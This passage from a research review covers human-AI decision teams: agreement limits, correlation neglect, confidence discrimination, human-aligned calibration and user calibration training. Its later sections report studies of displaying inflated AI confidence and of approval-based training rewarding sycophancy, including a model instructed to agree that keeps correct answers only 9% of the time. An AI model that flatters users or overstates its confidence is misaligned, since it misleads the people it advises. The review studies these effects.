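| How their mistakes overlap | They agree | Both are wrong | At least one is right |
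|---|---|---|---|
| Identical mistakes | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Two-thirds of each one's mistakes are shared | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Independent mistakes | 58% | 9% | 91% |
| No shared mistakes | 40% | 0% | 100% |

When both parties have accuracy a and agree on a share A of the questions, the highest accuracy the team can reach is

$$a+\frac{1-A}{2}$$

Each extra 10 points of agreement therefore lowers the limit by 5 points. Experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung and by Lu and Yin found that agreement makes people trust a partner more, so the partner people trust most may have the least to add.

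Disagreement makes complementarity possible, meaning that the team can do better than either party alone, but doesn't guarantee it. If the person and the AI are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and they disagree on 42%. A person who tosses a coin when they disagree gets half of those right, so the team scores 49% + 21% = 70%, the same as either alone. To get closer to 91%, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right, the person needs some sign of who is right, such as confidence that is higher on correct answers.

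A similar calculation applies to the models in Kural and colleagues' study. Davinci received the highest collaboration rating, but its users answered 66% of the questions correctly and could have reached at most 72% by choosing perfectly between its answers and their own. RoBERTa's users answered 69% correctly and could have reached up to 85%, depending on how their mistakes overlapped with the model's.

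People may also become too sure of an answer when a partner agrees for the same reasons they had. Suppose a clue makes someone 80% sure, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that has only the same clue also gives 80%. If the person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, they multiply the odds to get 16 to 1 and become 94% sure, although they have learned nothing new. Researchers call this correlation neglect.

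Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it makes decisions worse. In their model, a person who completely ignores the overlap adds up the two parties' log-odds:

$$\ell=\ell_H+\beta\,\ell_A$$

Here ℓ_H is the log-odds from the person's evidence, ℓ_A is the log-odds from the AI's, and β is the weight the person gives the AI. If λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, a weak enough AI makes the person less accurate whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2. At full weight (β = 1), this happens when the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

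The harm from double-counting shared evidence can be small. For example, a person might be 76.0% accurate alone and work with an AI that is 65% accurate and shares 90% of its evidence with them. By the model's formulas, the person's accuracy falls to 75.1% if they give the AI full weight and ignore the overlap. If they allowed for the overlap perfectly, their accuracy would still be about 76.0%, because the AI has little to add. Giving the AI less weight also reduces the harm, so some distrust can protect people who double-count evidence.

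Real users may instead give an AI's evidence too little weight. Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but couldn't show how well people allowed for overlap. People had little to double-count, since the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models.

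People may have given the AI low weight partly because they had less information. The researchers estimated the strength of the AI's evidence from up to 50 of its attempts at each question, while people saw only one response. Still, GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for people using it. People followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it in 92% would have raised the team's accuracy to nearly 88%. The same kind of rule did worse than people when the AI was Llama, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

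### An experiment to test the separation

To test whether shared confidence affects willingness to collaborate while accuracy affects trust, researchers need to vary the two independently. They could do this with four simulated systems, using the pattern of agreement from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. Participants would first answer 160 two-choice questions alone, hard enough to keep them about 70% accurate, and state their confidence in each answer. They would then see a different system's answers to each set of 40 questions and make their final choices.

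| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the person | Highest possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, shares confidence | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Accurate, doesn't share confidence | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Inaccurate, shares confidence | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, doesn't share confidence | 60% | 60% | 85% |

The two systems that share confidence would show the person's own confidence figures on the same questions, and would disagree with the person mainly where the person was unsure. The other two would show similar figures but attach them to different questions, chosen so that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all four systems. Average confidence would then be the same for every system, so the inaccurate ones would be more overconfident. This design combines accuracy with the absence of overconfidence, as the original claim about trust does,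 and separating them would require more systems.

Half of the participants would learn the right answer after each question, and the other half would receive no feedback. Everyone would work with all four systems, in varied order, to avoid a problem in Kural and colleagues' study, where each participant rated only one model. Nobody would be told which system was most like them. After each set, participants would complete the collaboration and cognitive trust scales. Both scales would use the same response format, and half of the participants would complete the trust scale first.

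The researchers would also record reliance in every disagreement and calculate Guo and colleagues' two losses. At the end, participants would choose one system to work with on a set of paid questions, and one to answer another set on its own. The second choice measures delegation, which requires more trust than working together.

The most informative comparison is between the accurate system that doesn't share the person's confidence and the inaccurate one that does. If the same people preferred to work with the inaccurate system but trusted the accurate one more, that would confirm the separation. Differences in wording couldn't explain such a reversal. The reversal should appear at least in the group with feedback, since Kural and colleagues' participants had seen which answers were right before they rated their model.

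The researchers would need about 120 people in each feedback group to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderately small reversal, in which the two preferences differ by an average of 0.3 standard deviations.

The claim that willingness and trust are separate would be refuted if both scales favoured the same system and if accuracy and shared confidence each affected the two scales about equally. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough to establish that the effects are about equal. The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, such as 0.2 standard deviations, and show that the confidence intervals exclude anything larger. If both scales favoured the same system but shared confidence affected willingness clearly more than trust, the two would be partly separate.

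The earlier experiments on advice suggest that people would rate the agreeing system higher on both scales if they got no feedback, and the accurate system higher on both if they did. That result would be evidence against a clean separation between the two scales.

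## How to improve the system and the user's judgement of it

When a team does worse than it could, developers can change the confidence the system shows or help users judge their own confidence better. Most experiments on such changes measured people's decisions, not their ratings, so the effects on collaboration ratings and cognitive trust are partly guesswork.

### Improving the system's discrimination

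Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much a team gains when the AI's discrimination improves. In their model, a person who is right with probability h takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than their own. Let θ be the AI's accuracy, and let d be the gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations of its log-odds. The team's accuracy is then

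$$h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]+\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}h-\operatorname{logit}\theta}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit x is ln(x/(1 − x)). The first term covers questions on which the AI is too unsure for the person to follow it, so they keep their own answer. The second covers questions on which the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The AUC is Φ(d/√2).

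In a test of the idea, 110 people watched moving dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated assistants, could revise their own answer, and were told the correct one. Each person did this 100 times. On their own, they were right 55% of the time. The table compares their final accuracy with the formula's result for someone who is always 55% likely to be right.

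| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Team accuracy by the formula | Team accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised. Even so, its users did significantly better than those who had a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.89 or less.

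A less accurate AI can be the better partner only if the person has some skill at the task. Someone with none should always follow the AI, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI and discrimination makes no difference.

The trade-off is also smaller for real language models, which usually have an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. By the formula, a person who is 55% accurate would do about as well with a 56% accurate AI that has an AUC of 0.85 as with a 66% accurate AI that has an AUC of 0.70. Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and AUC. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open-weight models on a reading comprehension test and found that the more accurate models generally had a higher AUC too, with a correlation of 0.84.

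Discrimination is harder to improve than calibration. A developer can often correct a finished model's calibration by rescaling its confidence, but rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUC stays the same. Improving discrimination usually means changing how the model is built or trained.

Better discrimination should raise cognitive trust, since Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers whose confidence indicated when they were right. It might also raise collaboration ratings, because users would have fewer answers to check. Li and Steyvers report no ratings of either kind.

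### Matching the system's confidence to the user's

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated system can mislead someone who sensibly combines its confidence with their own. For example, suppose a person has to guess whether a hidden card is red or black. They have a hunch, and an AI gives them a probability that the card is red. The four situations in the table are equally common.

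| | AI gives red 40% | AI gives red 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Person leans towards black | Card is red 60% of the time | Card is red 30% of the time |
| Person leans towards red | Card is red 20% of the time | Card is red 90% of the time |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the card is red in 40% of the games in the first column and 60% of those in the second. The person's hunches are also slightly informative. The best policy is to guess red in the top left and bottom right cells and black in the other two, which is right 75% of the time. But this requires a person who leans towards black to guess red when the AI's confidence in red is 40% and black when it is 60%. Someone who treats more confidence in red as a reason to guess red would not do that. Their best policy is to guess red only when they lean towards red and the AI's confidence in red is 60%, which is right 70% of the time.

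To prevent this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property they call human-alignment:

$$P(\text{red}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{red}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

Here h is the person's confidence in red and b is the AI's. If either rises and the other does not fall, red must not become less likely. The two can meet this condition while giving very different figures, so it is different from shared confidence. It is also unrelated to Kural and colleagues' "aligned model".

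One way to achieve human-alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would show 60% or 30% to users who lean towards black, and 20% or 90% to those who lean towards red. A user who guessed red whenever the AI's figure was above 50% would be right 75% of the time. This method requires the system to have a measure of the user's confidence before it shows its own.

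Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. The alignment error in the table is the largest drop in the actual chance of red from one case to another in which neither the participant's nor the AI's confidence in red was lower.

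| Cards people saw | Alignment error | AI's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, with the AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When their first guess was not the best one, people in the first two groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the third. Yet the AI in the third group had a lower calibration error than the AI in either of the first two. People in the third group also disagreed with the AI less, because the cards they saw had pulled their view towards its figure. On Kural and colleagues' account, they should have found the AI an attractive partner, even though it helped them least.

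The biased cards changed the quality of people's own evidence as well as the alignment, so the 15-point difference may not be due to alignment alone. Comparing the third and fourth groups is a fairer test, because both saw the same kinds of cards and only the AI's figures differed. Recalibration nearly halved the alignment error but made people only about 2 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess.

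Alignment may matter more over time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how quickly an ideal learner could work out when to follow an AI. If people distinguish four levels of confidence and the AI has 12, there are 48 combinations, and without alignment the learner may have to discover the best decision for each one separately. With perfect alignment, it needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of the person's confidence. Over T decisions, the losses from learning can grow in proportion to

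$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}\quad\text{without alignment, and at most}\quad\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}\quad\text{with it,}$$

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels. The learner here is an algorithm that sees the outcome of every decision, so real users would probably benefit less.

Human-alignment should make users' cognitive trust more accurate, which could raise or lower that trust. There is no clear reason to expect higher collaboration ratings, and they could even fall if people prefer partners whose confidence matches their own.

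### When overconfident advice helps

Exaggerating a system's confidence can improve people's decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to date paintings, identify cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes, with two possible answers to each question. Participants answered, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, and could then adjust their answer. The advice was really the average response of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.

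People changed their response at all only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how people would react to advice, then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, they displayed

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

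With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula gives the original confidence. Raising α makes confidence climb faster, and raising β sets a minimum. If β is 1, for example, the AI never shows less than 73% confidence in its answer. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends.

The researchers tested the inflated confidence with 50 new people per task in the United States and 50 for each of two tasks in Britain. Some people got the original version and others got the inflated one. In Britain, the inflated version raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

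This result depends on the advice being better than the user. Suppose a person with accuracy a starts accepting an AI's answer in an extra share s of their disagreements, without any sense of which party is right. If the AI's accuracy is b, the person's accuracy changes by

$$s\,(b-a)$$

People dated 64% of the paintings correctly on their own, and the advice was right on 90%. Accepting it in another 10% of disagreements would raise their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same change would have lowered it by 1.4 points. Consistent with this, the researchers found larger gains for paintings and cities than for sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was only 78% accurate.

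Participants had also been told to expect advice that was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy for paintings and cities. The exaggerated confidence may have partly made up for this. If so, an accurate description might have had some of the same effect without misleading participants.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed their theory partly to explain this finding, but human-alignment can't account for it. The formula keeps the AI's figures in the same order, so it doesn't change alignment or discrimination. The gain must have come from people giving the advice more weight.

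Participants never learned which answers were right, so the experiment didn't test how trust changes when users discover that the system is less reliable than it sounds. The betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues suggests that a run of confident errors would make users warier for a long time. Users who get feedback may also learn to discount the system's exaggerated confidence, as people did in Li and Steyvers' later experiment, and the benefit would then fade. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people don't adapt this way. They accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

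### Training users to judge their own confidence

A person who is too sure of a wrong answer will reject good advice however well the system expresses its confidence. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to calibrate users' confidence in their own answers. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation.

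In one study, 241 people made predictions without an AI. The researchers tested three ways of improving their calibration and compared them with a group that got no help. Some people had to explain why their prediction might be wrong. Others could bet on their answers. A third group first made 20 practice predictions, learned the right answers, and saw whether they tended to be too confident or not confident enough. Explaining why they might be wrong and practising with feedback both reduced people's calibration error, but betting had no significant effect. People found giving these explanations more demanding. Those who got no help were less well calibrated than people in the two successful groups, but thought their confidence was more appropriate.

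The researchers then tested feedback with 117 people advised by an AI that was 75% accurate. People who had practised with feedback were more accurate than those who hadn't, and they less often failed to benefit from correct advice. But they gave in to wrong advice about as often as before.

Most of this improvement may have come from people getting better at the task. Those who had practised were already 78% accurate before seeing the AI's answer, and seeing it didn't significantly raise their accuracy. They also weren't significantly more accurate when they disagreed with the AI, which is where better judgement about relying on it should show.

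The calibration training made people more likely to side with whichever party was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports less encouraging results from similar training. In the first study, 128 people predicted incomes and learned after each answer whether it was right and whether their confidence was appropriate. About 91% were overconfident overall, and fewer than 1% were underconfident. In the second study, 159 people received the same training plus a summary of their calibration. They then made 20 more predictions, either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance.

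People who continued alone did not become more accurate or better calibrated than they had been during training. Both kinds of assistance improved accuracy, and the kind in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice also improved calibration. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people moving towards the AI's answers and confidence without examining its advice critically. Copying a well-calibrated AI can make someone's stated confidence more accurate without improving their judgement of themselves.

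The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who hadn't. Cau and Spano gave everyone feedback from the start and compared later predictions with earlier ones, so the earlier predictions would already have included any quick benefit.

Neither project shows how calibrating users affects their willingness to work with an AI or their trust in it. If people judge a partner by whether it agrees with their confident answers, better calibration should make their cognitive trust more accurate, because they would less often blame the AI for disagreeing when they were confident but wrong. There is less reason to expect a change in collaboration ratings.

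### What happens if developers train on approval

Developers can also train a language model by rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly. If people prefer partners who share their confidence, the model may learn to agree with them and to sound sure.

Suppose the people rating the answers are right on 70% of two-choice questions. An honest model is right on 90%, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, so it agrees with them on 66% of questions. A second model always repeats the rater's view, so it agrees on 100% but is right on only 70%. Raters approve an answer if it is right when they know the correct answer, and otherwise if it matches their own. If they know the correct answer to a share f of the questions, the approval rates are

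$$\text{honest: } 0.90f+0.66(1-f),\qquad \text{agreeable: } 0.70f+1.00(1-f)$$

Training would favour the agreeable model unless raters knew the correct answer to more than 63% of the questions.

Real preference data show some of this effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people can prefer answers that agree with the user, even when these are no more truthful. Researchers call such agreement and flattery sycophancy.

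Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three sets of instructions and with no special instructions. They told it to put accuracy before agreement ("objective"), to be supportive and criticise gently ("soft"), or to agree even at the expense of the facts ("hard"). The first two columns of results use different sets of questions.

| Version | Right answers without pressure | Right answers after a user repeatedly disagreed | Accepted the user's assumptions |
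|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 20% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Soft | 54% | 45% | 59% |
| Hard | 54% | 9% | 72% |

The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss three contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version each. On average, people rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the version with no special instructions 4.41 and 4.26. The soft and hard versions scored no better than the one with no special instructions, which was already fairly agreeable.

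Satisfaction and trust fell together here, which is further evidence against a clean separation between the two. But people were discussing opinions, and they couldn't see that the objective version was better at keeping to correct answers on factual questions. Its instructions also affected its tone, which participants may have disliked more than its disagreement. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of their final drafts.

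In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one. They also had more cognitive trust in the sycophantic model, meaning confidence in its capability and reliability. A developer who trained on trust ratings instead of collaboration ratings would therefore have much the same problem of rewarding sycophancy.

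People can also choose an agreeable model without thinking it gives better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective. This fits the idea that willingness to work with a system can depend on something other than its judgement.

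Flattery can lower trust when people notice it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several participants wrote that an agent's readiness to agree made them sceptical of its answers, and ten complained that overly agreeable agents argued poorly. Others liked having their views acknowledged, and one thought it was fine for an AI to change its position if the user had good arguments.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests that people prefer neutral or mildly affirming responses. Participants rated responses to personal and workplace conflicts, with tones from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived quality was lower for critical responses and also fell as flattery became stronger. In most cases, extreme flattery didn't seem warmer either.

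These results are compatible if people like agreement until it becomes obvious. Training on approval would then tend to produce a model that agrees as much as it can without arousing suspicion, and its users would have little reason to doubt it. Obvious flattery is arguably less dangerous because it makes people wary.

Developers can reduce the problem by showing raters the correct answer before they rate. They can also reward a model's confidence with the Brier score instead of leaving it to raters. If a model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its expected score is

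$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

This is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average if it gives its confidence as 70%, and 0.29 if it gives 99%. If raters preferred answers that sounded sure, the model would get better ratings by giving 99%.

Neither remedy works for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a four-day week is a good idea. For these, developers could at least find out whether people object to disagreement or to the way a model expresses it. They could vary a model's warmth and its readiness to agree independently, and measure collaboration ratings and cognitive trust for each combination.
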